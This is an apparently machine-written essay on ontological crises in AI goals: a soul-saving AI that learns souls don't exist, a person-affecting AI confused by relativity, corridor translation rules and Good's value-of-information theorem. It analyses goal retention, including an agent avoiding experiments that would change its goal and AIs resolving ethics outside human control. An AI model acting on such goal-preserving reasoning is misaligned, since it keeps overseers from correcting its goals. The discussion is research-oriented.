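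Changes to the high-level model itself remain an open problem. The discovery about chili is a mild example, because "warmth" was already a high-level category when it split in two. The change is more drastic when the high-level thing turns out not to exist. Scientists once thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. Someone who valued the fluid itself would find nothing in modern physics that it is made of. They might do better to return to their original reason for valuing it.

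## Sending souls to heaven when there are no souls

People who valued caloric could still have warmth after physicists gave the fluid up. The physicist Max Tegmark described a goal that loses everything it refers to. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and get them to church more often. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that nobody has a soul. Tegmark asks "Now what?" and leaves the question open. (The problem doesn't depend on whether souls exist, only on what the agent comes to believe.)

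A commenter under Wei Dai's post about the coin robot argued that this problem is far harder than learning that something valuable is made of smaller parts. If everything real can be reduced to physical things and logic, a goal that refers only to real things can in principle be restated in those terms. For the temperature agent, this required a rule, g, for calculating warmth from the atoms, and the rule could be corrected by experiment.

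For the soul-saving agent, g takes a complete description of the world and returns the number of souls that have reached heaven. If there are no souls, the correct output is always 0. More experiments won't help, because that output is not an error.

Another commenter suggested combining the process by which people form their picture of the world with the process by which they judge what is in that picture. The combined process values the world directly, and it does assign a value to souls. Believers think a soul has been saved when a kind and devout person dies, so the process values kind and devout lives. But because it responds to the signs of salvation, it would value a convincing but insincere deathbed confession as much as a sincere one, which is the same problem the coin robot had with bottle caps.

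### Working for a one-in-a-million chance

An agent that reasons with probabilities may never become certain that there are no souls. Evidence can make their existence arbitrarily improbable, but under Bayes' rule the probability reaches zero only if the evidence would have been impossible in a world with souls.

Suppose the agent now gives souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and there are ten billion people. If souls exist, preaching will send all of them to heaven. The expected number of saved souls is then

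10,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

If the agent also values curing people of a fatal disease, and values each cure as much as a saved soul, it will choose preaching over a vaccine that would cure 9,000 people.

In a reply to Tegmark, Yudkowsky considered an agent whose goal is to send souls to heaven when there are no souls. He thought its behaviour was undefined until somebody specified more about its design, but that it might well choose most of its actions for the sake of improbable worlds with hidden souls, with its utility function unchanged.

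The programmer has to decide how the agent should value worlds without souls. One rule gives every such world a utility of 0. Another leaves these worlds out of the expected utility calculation and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Let p be the probability that souls exist, and S(a) the number that action a would save if they do. The first rule makes the action worth p × S(a), and the second makes it worth S(a). Multiplying every action's value by the same p doesn't change how the actions rank, so under both rules the agent keeps working for souls, even if p is one in a trillion.

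The rules differ once the agent has a second aim. Let C(a) be the number of people action a cures, and assume that medicine works equally well with or without souls.

| Rule for soulless worlds | Value of an action | Preaching | A vaccine that cures a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count saved souls as 0 | p × S(a) + C(a) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Leave these worlds out | S(a) + C(a) | 10,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

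With the first rule, the agent switches to the vaccine once p falls below one in 10,000. With the second, it keeps preaching forever, as though souls certainly existed, because the worlds it considers almost certain don't affect its choice.

The remaining probability may not even be on the religion the programmers had in mind. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that souls exist and act on the brain, and nearly 0.1 that there are none. It assigns a probability of one in ten million to a third possibility, that souls leave no physical trace and reach heaven only if the body is buried facing north. It then runs ten experiments on the brain, and each result is ten times as likely if no soul is acting on the brain.

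After the experiments, the probability that ordinary souls exist is about nine in ten billion. The results were as likely with traceless souls as with no souls at all, so they support both hypotheses equally, and the probability of traceless souls rises to one in a million. Preaching would save an expected nine ordinary souls, while burying everyone facing north would save an expected 10,000 traceless ones. The agent therefore gives up on compassion and starts planning north-facing burials.

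A believer might also put God above everything else and use other considerations only to break ties. Another commenter under Wei Dai's post thought that if God were removed from such a person's picture of the world, the tie-breakers would become all that mattered. Dai replied that the believer would carry on as before, because a Bayesian can't give God a probability of zero, and if God has absolute priority, any probability above zero is enough to outweigh the other considerations. But Dai doubted that anyone has such preferences, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands.

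### Whether losing faith is an ontological crisis

The LessWrong wiki calls a believer's loss of faith "a clear example" of an ontological crisis. Dai thought it was at most a very mild one. The believer's old world contained gods, the self, other people and ordinary matter. The new one contains all of these except the gods, and can be seen as a special case of the old one with zero gods. Replacing people and objects with microscopic particles would be a much bigger change.

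The commenter objected that this was the wrong thing to look at. Someone who derived every duty from the single principle that people ought to do what God wants, and then stopped believing in God, would have no principles left, however little else had changed. Dai doubted that people's values work this way, even if they say so. For most believers, pleasing God is probably one aim among many, so they can stop professing the principle and keep pursuing their other aims.

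One reader's experience partly supports this. The reader reported being depressed for about two weeks after giving up the belief that the universe has meaning, then deciding that people care about things because of how they are built, and finding life better than before. We can't tell from one recovery how often people recover, and another commenter pointed out that people do sometimes go out of their minds over nihilism.

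Dai was measuring how much of the believer's *model* changes, but the objection is about how much of the *goal* is left. Removing souls from a machine's model is a small change, but it leaves the machine with nothing to achieve if saving souls was its only goal.

Whether this case counts as an ontological crisis depends on the definition. If the agent's old model could already describe a world without souls, and its goal gave that world a utility of 0, then learning that there are no souls is only ordinary updating. The goal already assigns a value to every state, so de Blanc's method has nothing to translate. Yudkowsky's broader description includes any case where the best-supported model of the world contains nothing to which the utility function assigns value, so it plainly covers the soul-saving agent.

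Tegmark also chose souls because he thought the corridor example arguably had a clear best answer, whereas he doubted that anything would deserve to be called a solution when the goal turns out to have been confused from the start.

### Drop it, replace it or go back

Arbital describes someone who believed in caloric and came to think it made warmth good. When the theory fails, this person could give up on warmth. They could also look for the closest thing to caloric in modern physics, which might be electricity. Or they could return to the good feelings they had about warmth before they heard of caloric, and attach those to whatever really makes things warm.

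Yudkowsky calls the last option "rewind and rescue". It seems clearly better here, because this person valued caloric only as an explanation of something they already liked, and the closest thing to caloric may not keep anyone warm.

Someone who believed that "good" simply means "wanted by God" and then stops believing in God faces the same choice. They could despair, or they could find the nearest thing to God and treat its wishes as the standard of goodness. They could also return to the moral feelings that made the theory attractive and work out what those imply in a world without God. A commenter under Dai's post proposed a version of the second option, which is to do what God *would* want if God existed, and thought this no more incoherent than having any other fictional character as a role model.

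As with warmth, we can't choose between these responses on the basis of consistency, but Yudkowsky expects a person who is still confused to find going back the most attractive and despair the least attractive.

The options are easier to compare in an example from an online discussion of the *pointers problem*, the problem of making an AI's goal refer to the things people value. In the example, people justify almost everything they do by saying it makes their ancestors happy, then learn that the ancestors no longer exist. A participant listed four ways they might respond. The table applies these to a family that cares for its elderly parents and burns a tenth of its rice as an offering.

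| Response | Elderly parents | The rice |
|---|---|---|
| Give up every value that depended on ancestors | Care ends, unless there is another reason for it | Burning ends |
| Keep all the same values without the justification | Care continues | Burning continues |
| Honour the ancestors in a more abstract sense | Care continues | Burning continues |
| Keep most values, but correct those that the belief had distorted | Care continues | Burning probably ends |

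The second and third responses lead to the same behaviour until the family faces a decision that tradition doesn't cover, such as whether to sell the farm. If the family still honours its ancestors in the abstract, it can ask what they would have wanted, whereas the practices alone give it no guidance.

The fourth response is closest to going back and seems the most reasonable, but it requires the family to know which values the belief justified and which it created. They can probably tell, because they love their parents and dislike being hungry, and neither feeling depends on what they believe about ancestors.

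Going back can also lose something worth keeping. Arbital's example is the principle that all sapient beings should have rights. Babies aren't born believing this, and Yudkowsky thinks people may have reached it partly through the belief that God created all human souls equal and loved them equally. Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. Someone who stopped believing in souls and threw out every moral idea that had depended on them might throw out equal rights too. But Arbital also notes that people are very bad at building moral theories, so a rule that preserves as many as possible will preserve a lot of incoherent and cruel ones. The page leaves open how to decide which to keep.

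### What a machine could go back to

Suppose the soul-saving agent's designers had told it to look for the nearest substitute. The closest thing to a soul might be the pattern of information in a brain, and the closest thing to heaven might be a pleasant computer simulation. The agent could then scan people's brains, whether or not they wanted it to, and perhaps destroy the brains in the process. The simulations would fit the designers' instruction but might not give anyone what they wanted.

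If the agent goes back to the designers' motive instead, what it should do depends on that motive. If they wanted people to live happily past the age at which they now die, it should work on medicine. If they wanted people to be kind to one another, it can continue with part of its original plan. If they feared that anyone who failed to reach heaven would suffer in hell, the discovery shows that this danger doesn't exist, and the agent has nothing left to do.

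The utility function contains none of these motives, only a count of souls. A human who stops believing in souls still has the feelings that came before the belief, but this agent had no earlier motives.

Arbital describes hypothetical aliens in a similar position. They are born with the sense that the right thing to do is whatever their Hive Queen commands, and that she knows everything. Then they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything. They can't go back to an earlier feeling, because this one is inborn. They might decide to accept commands from a Queen who knows a great deal, or try to build a superintelligent Queen who knows as much as possible. Yudkowsky thinks they would more likely ask the Queen what to do.

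The soul-saving agent could likewise ask its programmers what to do, if they had designed it to take their answer into account. But an agent that cares only about the number of saved souls has no reason to act on an answer about medicine. The programmers would have to build in the reason for the goal, or a rule for consulting them, before the agent learned that souls don't exist.

Designers could also plan for the possibility that a goal refers to something that doesn't exist. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that a superintelligent AI might work out what is objectively right and adopt it as its goal. Häggström is inclined to think that there is no objective morality to find. He suggests telling the AI to shut itself down if it discovers this, or to do something else that its designers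 have judged harmless.

Shutting the agent down is a way of dropping the term without leaving the agent free to act however it likes. A probabilistic agent needs a threshold for shutting down, since it may never be certain that the term refers to nothing. If the designers told the soul-saving agent to stop when the probability of souls fell below one in a thousand, it would stop after the fourth of its ten experiments, when it was still preaching and had no interest in graves. The designers have to judge where to set the threshold, though, and also foresee which of the goal's terms might fail.

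### Tegmark's claim about physical goals

From cases like this one, Tegmark concluded that, among the goals people can program today, only those expressed purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent. Words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" describe preferences that humans evolved, and a superintelligent AI might find no rigorous definition for these words. To apply such a word to the whole future of the universe, the AI would need a value for more than a googolplex of particle arrangements. Most of these contain no stars, planets or people, so humans have no experience from which to judge how good they would be.

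Tegmark wasn't recommending physical goals. An AI that maximised entropy would work towards a uniform universe in which nothing happens. He also considered maximising the universe's computing capacity or the amount of consciousness in it, but doubted that ten billion people in unbearable pain would be better than nine billion happy people. Since humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any physics problem, he expected an AI with a rigorous physical goal could usually do better without them.

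The temperature agent is a problem for his claim, because its goal concerned a physical quantity, yet two definitions of that quantity stopped agreeing when the physics changed. In the eighteenth century, caloric was also thought to be a physical quantity. A machine built then to collect as much caloric as possible would now be pursuing something that doesn't exist, as the soul-saving agent is.

Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Tegmark. Nobody knows the final laws of physics, so a utility function defined over exact states of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, would lead to an ontological crisis if that theory were even slightly wrong. Tegmark's guarantee might hold for quantities that appear in the final theory, but nobody can program those yet.

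It is also doubtful that *only* physical goals are safe. AIXI's total reward remains defined whatever it comes to believe about physics. Tegmark gives winning a chess game as an example of a well-defined goal, and that goal stays well defined even if the pieces turn out to be made of quantum fields. He could fairly answer that chess is a limited task, while his claim is about an AI that controls the entire future of the universe. But that answer also weakens his examples of physical goals, because unknown physics matters most when a goal covers the future of the universe.

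Yudkowsky pointed out that people learned that brains are made of neurons without losing their sense of what it means to be happy. This doesn't guarantee that the concept of happiness will survive new physics, and Tegmark denied only that there is such a guarantee. But it does suggest that the concept has so far held up better than the concept of caloric did.

Häggström called Tegmark's paper very interesting in 2014 and discussed it again in a journal article, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). The article treats it as one of four criticisms of the leading theory about what a superintelligent AI would want. That theory, developed by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and by Bostrom, predicts among other things that such an AI will protect whatever final goal it has. Häggström concludes that the criticisms justify some caution about the theory's predictions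 but are "far from conclusive". The soul-saving agent gives some support to that conclusion, because it can learn that souls almost certainly don't exist and still have no reason to want anything else.

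## Caring about people who exist now, and whether a correct resolution exists

The agent's new model had no souls in it, so its goal no longer referred to anything. A new model can also contain too many things that a goal could refer to. The blogger Peter McCluskey described such a case in *ontological crises* (2018). Most published examples make it fairly obvious what humans would want, but in this one McCluskey didn't know what he would want himself.

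The programmer of a powerful AI holds a strict version of the *person-affecting view*, on which only people who exist now matter. (McCluskey notes that the view's more sophisticated defenders do count future people, and object only to comparing them with people who would have existed in some other future.) The programmer also thinks in Newtonian terms, assuming that time is the same everywhere in the universe. The AI accepts changes to its ethics only from the programmer, who then dies. Much later, people from Earth have settled in other galaxies, and the AI uses relativity, in which "now" in a distant place depends on how the observer is moving.

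### How far "now" moves

Suppose one observer is at rest and another is moving towards a distant planet. As they pass each other, the moving observer counts a later moment on the planet as the present. The difference is

shift = vd / c²

where v is the speed, d is the distance to the planet and c is the speed of light. If the observer is moving away, the shift is towards an earlier moment.

For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, very small speeds are enough. A computer on the equator moves at 465 metres per second as the Earth rotates, which is about 1.55 millionths of the speed of light. That shifts "now" in the galaxy by 1.55 millionths of 2.5 million years, or about 4 years, and twelve hours later the shift is 4 years the other way. The Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second shifts it by about 250 years, and reverses the shift every six months. (These are the largest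 shifts, for a galaxy that lies in the direction of the motion.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* retells an example from the physicist Roger Penrose, in which two friends walk past each other in the street, one towards the Andromeda galaxy and one away from it. The moments in Andromeda that count as "now" for each friend are nearly six days apart. If a space fleet sets off from there between those two moments, it has already left according to one friend but not the other.

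No physical test can show that one of these presents is the real one. The logician Arthur Prior thought this might only mean that physics can't tell us everything, and that a distant event is either happening or not, even if nobody can ever find out which. Others think relativity is a problem for *presentism*, the view that only present things exist, though Wüthrich (2012) notes a recent run of essays defending it in *The fate of presentism in modern physics*. The AI could say that a colonist exists relative to one observer and not to another, but Kurt Gödel thought that existence "cannot be relativized without destroying its meaning completely".

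The choice of observer would make little practical difference if the colonists lived for 80 years, because everyone alive in that galaxy now, under any definition of "now" that the Earth's motion could produce, would be dead long before a message from Earth arrived. So suppose they live for ten million years.

### Six ways to reread the goal

McCluskey lists six things the AI might do. The table applies them to five colonists in the distant galaxy, with birth dates given by a clock at rest relative to the Sun.

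| Who counts as existing now | Born 3 million years ago | Born 100 years ago | Due in 100 years | Due in 1 million years | Due in 3 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone already born by the AI's own reckoning | Yes | About 7½ months a year | About 4½ months a year | No | No |
| Anyone already born by a standard clock (here the Sun's) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anyone whose birth the AI could have seen by now | Yes | No | No | No | No |
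| Anyone whose birth the AI can no longer affect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone, whenever they are born | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whoever the programmer's underlying reason implies | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

McCluskey's first guess was that the AI would use its own reckoning of who exists now, since this adds nothing to the programmer's words. But then the colonist due in 100 years matters to the AI only while the Earth is moving towards the galaxy fast enough. The AI could order a supply ship for that colonist in June and cancel it in December, spending resources on both decisions without learning anything in between. Copies of the AI moving at different speeds would disagree by centuries about when distant people start to matter, even though they agree about all the facts. A commenter under the post added that such an AI should never change its speed, because that could change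 its ethics. If it ran on several moving machines, its parts could disagree.

One possible defence comes from an online discussion of the *incompatibility of moral realism and time discounting*. One participant held that any sensible moral theory should prescribe the same actions in every frame of reference (the system an observer uses to assign places and times to events). Another replied that some theories do give different people conflicting aims, for instance by giving each person special duties to their own family. This reply might justify a disagreement between two AIs, but it hardly justifies a single AI disagreeing with itself every six months.

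A standard clock would end the seasonal changes. The commenter thought this was closest to what the programmer meant, because a Newtonian believes the whole universe shares a single present. The AI could then work out which frame the programmer would have considered the true one. McCluskey replied that he shouldn't be surprised at the disagreement, because the programmer was confused in a way McCluskey was unsure how to fix.

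Someone would still have to choose a reference frame to define "now". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frequently Asked Questions about Time*, the customary frame is fixed to an observatory in London. But London turns with the Earth, so applying this frame literally to the distant galaxy would shift "now" there by up to 2.4 years in each direction every day. A frame fixed to the Sun would be steadier, as would one based on the radiation left over from the Big Bang, but the Sun moves through that radiation at about 370 kilometres per second. For a galaxy that far away in the direction of this motion, the two frames disagree by about 3,000 years.

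The next two rules in the table use *light cones*. The past light cone of a particular place and time contains every event whose light could have reached that place by then, and the future light cone contains every event that a signal sent from there at that time could reach. All observers agree on both, however they are moving. The philosopher Howard Stein used the past light cone to define which events have already happened relative to a given point. Under his definition, an event's present contains only that event. The philosopher Craig Callender objected that a present should contain more than that.

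Counting only people whose births the AI could have seen makes sense for someone who thinks people aren't real until we could in principle have observed them. McCluskey doubted that this belief is the main motive for the person-affecting view. The rule also works poorly for an AI meant to help people, because news of a birth takes time to arrive and help takes just as long to go back. The AI can both count and help someone who lives for 80 years only if they are within 40 light years.

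If the AI instead counts everyone whose birth it can no longer affect, it never has to value people just because it might cause them to exist, which could be what the programmer wanted. But if ten million colonists are born each year, the AI must already count 25 trillion people who, in the Sun's reference frame, are not yet born. McCluskey expected many advocates to dislike this rule, since some of them seem to want a theory that lets them avoid considering astronomical numbers of people.

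The last two options stop relying on the present altogether. The AI might conclude that the objectively correct morality gives people the same weight whenever they are born. Or it might conclude that the person-affecting view would not have achieved what the programmer wanted from it, and guess what he would have chosen instead. McCluskey found both unsettling because they take the AI's ethics out of human control. McCluskey would choose the second if the programmer would have given up the person-affecting view. But to keep the case hard, he stipulates that the programmer would reasonably have thought a different option served some of his own goals.

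"People who exist now" is as high-level a concept as tables and chairs, but the new physics still changed its meaning. Demski and Garrabrant's point that values about high-level things survive changes in physics therefore doesn't help here.

### Criteria for a correct resolution

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes the aim as making sure that a change in the agent's model doesn't change the effect of its goal. This is a good standard where the old goal had a definite effect, but the programmer's goal never had one for the colonist due in 100 years. The sources and cases so far suggest some more specific criteria:

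- The new goal agrees with the old one in familiar cases.
- It doesn't depend on labels, as de Blanc required.
- When an old possibility splits, the values of its parts average out to the old value.
- It contains no arbitrary parameter.
- It comes out the same by whatever route the agent reached its new model.
- The designer would approve of it on reflection.
- It is what someone would have valued if they had always known the truth, as Yudkowsky suggests.

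Familiar cases clearly rule out only the rule that ignores birth dates, because it counts children on Earth who have not been born yet. Light takes less than a twentieth of a second to cross the Earth, so the first four rules in the table agree about everyone on Earth except a baby born in that interval.

The ban on labels is more demanding. *Moral relativity*, a post about discounting the welfare of future people, argues that a good moral theory, like a good physical theory, must not depend on the observer's orientation or velocity. The AI's own reckoning fails this standard, while the two light-cone rules meet it. But the light-cone rules are far from what a Newtonian means by "now", since each moves the boundary between existing and not existing by 2.5 million years.

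A standard clock can also pass if a physical object such as the Sun defines it, but the choice of object is then arbitrary. This is harmless in ordinary timekeeping, where people only need to use the same clock, but for the AI it determines which colonists get help. Someone who agreed with Prior might spread probability over all the possible presents, so that a colonist could count as 0.4 of a person. The choice of distribution would then be arbitrary instead, because no probability distribution over velocities looks the same to every observer.

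Keeping the average value the same hardly restricts the AI. Suppose it gave each existing person a value of 1, and one in a billion of them turn out to exist now for some observers but not for others. The AI could give those people a value of 0 and keep the average at 1 by raising everyone else's value to about 1.000000001.

The programmer is dead, but the AI could try to predict what he would approve of. His verdict might depend on which physics he had in mind. McCluskey reports that when he thinks in terms of relativity, calling people real or unreal based on a time coordinate seems mind-boggling, but when he switches back to Newtonian physics, it seems reasonable again.

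The test of imagining someone who had always known the truth works well for warmth, because children have feelings about warmth whatever physics they later learn, but nobody is born with feelings about who exists now in another galaxy. A programmer who grew up with relativity might never have adopted this goal, in which case the test replaces the goal instead of translating it. According to Arbital, a rescue should also add as little complexity as possible. That favours using the AI's own reckoning of "now", even though who counts as existing now would then change with the seasons.

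### Two routes to the same corridor

A corridor like de Blanc's makes it easier to see how the route can matter. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand in the second. It later discovers that there are six. Suppose it translates its goal by relative position, giving each new place the utility of the old place whose fraction of the way along the corridor is closest to its own. If two old places are equally close, it averages their utilities.

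The four old places are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 of the way along, and the six new ones are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The second and third new places, at 0.2 and 0.4, are both nearest to the second old place, at 1/3, so each gets a utility of 1.

Now suppose the agent first comes to believe that there are five places, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The place at 0.25 is nearest to 1/3, so it gets 1. The place at 0.5 is halfway between 1/3 and 2/3, so it gets 0.5, and the others get 0. When the agent then learns about the sixth place, 0.2 gets 1 because it is nearest to 0.25, while 0.4 and 0.6 each get 0.5 because they are nearest to 0.5.

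| Route | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 | New 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From four places straight to six | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From four to five, then to six | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents end up with the same true model of the corridor, but they can act differently. Suppose they are both in new 4 and each step subtracts 0.3 from the value of the outcome. The first agent moves to new 3, for a net value of 0.7. The second stays in new 4, which is worth 0.5 to it, because moving would give it only 0.2 at new 3 or 0.4 at new 2. They act differently only because the second agent used to hold a false belief.

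This matching rule is simpler than de Blanc's search. But that search also split the middle of five places almost evenly, and de Blanc tested it on only one change of model, so a second change might cause the same trouble.

One remedy is to keep the original goal and model, and always translate directly from them to the latest model. The agent then gets 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 no matter how many mistaken corridors it believed in along the way. But the agent would also ignore anything useful it learned in between, such as a programmer's remark about which of the five places they preferred. It may also be much harder to connect the first model directly with the latest one than to go through the theories that came between them.

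Some rules give the same answer by every route without this remedy. A rule that counts from the left always translates the goal to the second place. A rule that counts from the right translates it to the third place from that end, which is new 4 in a corridor of six, whether or not the translation goes through five places first. These two rules send the agent to different places, so the test can expose a bad rule but can't show which of several good ones is right. A rule that gives every place a utility of 0 also passes.

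The relativity AI could have a similar problem. If it learned special relativity first, it would find that all frames moving at constant velocity are equivalent, and it might drop the idea of a universal present and adopt a light-cone rule. If it went directly from Newton to modern cosmology, it might notice the frame in which radiation from the Big Bang looks the same in every direction, and use that frame's time to define "now". Its final physics could be the same in both cases, but it would care about different people.

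### One answer, several or none

The commenter who favoured a standard clock saw the problem as one of interpretation, where the right answer depends on what the programmer meant. The commenter suggested that designers should generally give an AI a law and specify the kind of world the law applies to. The AI should then look for a world of that kind that explains its inputs and responds to its actions, and apply the law there. This is a reasonable way to read instructions, but several Newtonian worlds fit the relativistic one, each with a different "now". The commenter accepted that it might be unclear which frame the programmer had treated as absolute, and that strongly curved spacetime would also cause difficulties.

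Yudkowsky thinks that, as with warmth, several resolutions can be consistent, and so can several rules for interpreting someone's moral theories. An AI could keep a theory unless doing so meant stretching it enormously, distrust any theory that came from fragile reasoning, or discard all theories and start again from the person's feelings. Arbital describes all three rules as potentially reasonable. The person-affecting programmer might keep his view under the first rule and lose it under the third.

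One suggestion on the page is to let a single person see where the rules lead and reject any that horrify them. The page also gives the objection that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little the future would think of a glorious death in battle. The advice that we *should* rescue our values is also circular, because its notion of "should" may itself need rescuing. Yudkowsky accepts the circularity and calls it self-consistent, but self-consistency alone does not single out one answer.

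In the post about the coin robot, Wei Dai considered the possibility that an ontological crisis has no correct resolution. Many people dislike arbitrariness in ethics, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values. Evolution built human world models haphazardly, and perhaps no translation of such a model is principled enough. If so, Dai thought, feelings of nihilism might be legitimate.

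A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions. If we require only that the robot still collect coins in the surroundings it was built for, a great many translated goals qualify. Further requirements reduce the number, but the commenter saw no reason to expect them to rule out every goal, unless we require the correct translation to be the only possible one.

The corridor supports this reply. Counting from the left gives the same answer by every route, and so does counting from the right. If a correct translation has to be unique, neither is correct, but otherwise both may be. Much of the disagreement between "several answers" and "no answer" therefore seems to be about whether an arbitrary choice disqualifies a resolution. For the agent in the corridor it shouldn't, because the programmer can say which end they were counting from. An arbitrary choice is more worrying in McCluskey's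 case, where nobody is left to ask and the choice decides who gets help.

Dai hoped that one general method for moving between ontologies might settle many ethical problems at once. Pärnpuu argues that the ontological crisis is many problems, which vary in difficulty and need different methods. Moving to a finer-grained model of the same environment is one kind of problem, and having a goal such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister is another. If Pärnpuu is right, a correct resolution may exist for some crises but not others.

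### Whether there is a boundary to find

An AI might be able to learn the boundary of a human concept from examples, even if the human can't describe it. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that this idea leads to an absurd result.

In its main example, people want to know whether a diamond is still in a vault. They can answer correctly in an "easy set" of cases, but a powerful AI may propose plans too complicated for them to judge. A second program, called a reporter, learns from the easy cases to read the answer from the AI's internal calculations. Under the post's requirements, the reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no, and must answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

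Suppose this works. The newly answered cases can join the easy set, and the process can start again with a new reporter. As long as there is always another AI whose calculations contain enough information for the next step, the process can stop only when every case has a correct answer. Guaranteeing a correct answer to one extra case at each step therefore guarantees correct answers to all of them, including cases so strange that people would have to rethink what they meant by the question.

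The post argues that this is unreasonable because the way people extend a concept depends on what they value, and the easy cases contained only answers to factual questions. A plan that turned the diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom, wouldn't matter, because the diamond would be just as good. If a surgical robot did the same to someone's dog, the dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog does no harm, so the robot would have to know what people want from a healthy dog to treat mirroring differently.

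The post doesn't prove that such a reporter is impossible, and commenters disputed its argument. Some thought the repetition added nothing, because a program can't get more information out of the easy cases than they contain. One of the post's writers agreed, but said the repeated steps might only be a slow way of extracting that information. The open question was how far beyond the easy cases it would help. Another commenter suggested lowering confidence as the reporter moves away from the easy cases. If each round has a 99% chance of being right when the earlier ones were, the chance that 100 rounds are all right is about 37%.

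A different commenter proposed a more direct argument. If two possible settings have the same answers for all the easy cases but different answers for some harder case, a reporter that must never wrongly say yes has to say no to the harder case in both. In the corridor example, if people have labelled only corridors of four places, "second from the left" and "third from the right" both fit every label, so the reporter can't safely approve either new 2 or new 4 in a corridor of six.

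The writer answered that by this reasoning no program could learn to tell cats from dogs, since the labelled pictures always fit some other question too. This reply is a good reason to think a program can often learn what people mean, but an image classifier doesn't need a guarantee that it will never be wrong. The commenter's argument seems to rule out such a guarantee, but not ordinary learning.

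Other replies questioned the assumption that a true boundary exists. The writer had defended it by arguing that without a true boundary, the reporter has no fact to be right about, so there is no safety guarantee. One commenter answered that assuming a correct answer in every case meant assuming "the whole ball game". Another pointed out that the post had started with cases where the question has an objective answer but drifted into cases where its meaning is unclear.

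The commenter who objected to the assumption also suggested a way to do without it. The boundary could exist for only some cases, and the reporter could answer "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner could then choose a future in which the diamond is unambiguously safe, without anyone having to decide whether a heap of diamond dust counts.

This works for the diamond because some plan normally leaves it in the vault. The relativity AI has no such plan for the colonist due in 100 years. It has to decide whether to send the supply ship, and the colonist's status is ambiguous either way.

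## Refusing an experiment that would change the goal

The agents in the earlier cases adopted a new model first and dealt with their goals afterwards. An agent that can predict how a discovery would change its goal can instead avoid making the discovery.

In his paper about the soul-saving AI, Tegmark follows Omohundro and Bostrom in listing things that would help an AI achieve almost any goal, including a better model of the world and goal retention. To illustrate goal retention, he asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones. Tegmark notes that the AI may be unable to have both, because a better model may reveal that its old goal was misguided or undefined.

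Tegmark draws his evidence from people, noting that children become more intelligent as they grow up and don't always keep their childhood goals. He also points out that people who understand evolution still use contraceptives, which defeats the "goal" of passing on their genes. That example supports him less than it seems to because, as Tegmark explains, evolution gave people a desire for sex, and people who use contraceptives still have it. Most of them never had the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, so they haven't given it up.

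### Why free information is usually worth having

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse gains $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 otherwise, so the best choice is not to bet. But the first horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and the second has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the horse more likely to win, for an expected gain of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25.

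The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

On the left, the agent learns a result e and then takes the best action a given that result. On the right, it has to choose one action without knowing the result. The left side is larger if the agent might learn something that would change its choice. Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this theorem in the 1920s.

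In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof by imagining a government that wants to maximize total income. It will do at least as well by choosing the best tax rates for each state separately as by setting the same rates nationwide, because it could always choose the same rates for every state. Likewise, an agent can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to seek information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the result as a Bayesian agent trusting a more informed version of itself.

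The theorem requires that the experiment not affect what the agent cares about. As an example of an experiment that does, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms's counterexample is a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the experiment and then picks the worst action available.

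Neth argues that nobody should be certain of updating correctly. Suppose you have a chance m of misinterpreting the forecast and backing the wrong horse, and your expected loss if you do is $1.25. Hearing the forecast is then worth 0.25 × (1 − m) − 1.25 × m, or 0.25 − 1.5m. If m is above 1/6, you are better off not hearing it.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure of Good's theorem. A clock has no markings, and its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction down to three neighbouring numbers, but doesn't tell you which three. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three are even, so after looking you will think "even" has a 2/3 chance, and vice versa. If somebody sells bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay $1, you will buy the losing one every time. You know this beforehand, so you shouldn't look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge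 that some philosophers would describe the evidence differently, in which case the example would no longer contradict the theorem.

The most important condition for an ontological crisis is that the utility function stays the same. Neth explicitly assumes this and sets aside experiences that change what a person wants.

### An experiment worth refusing

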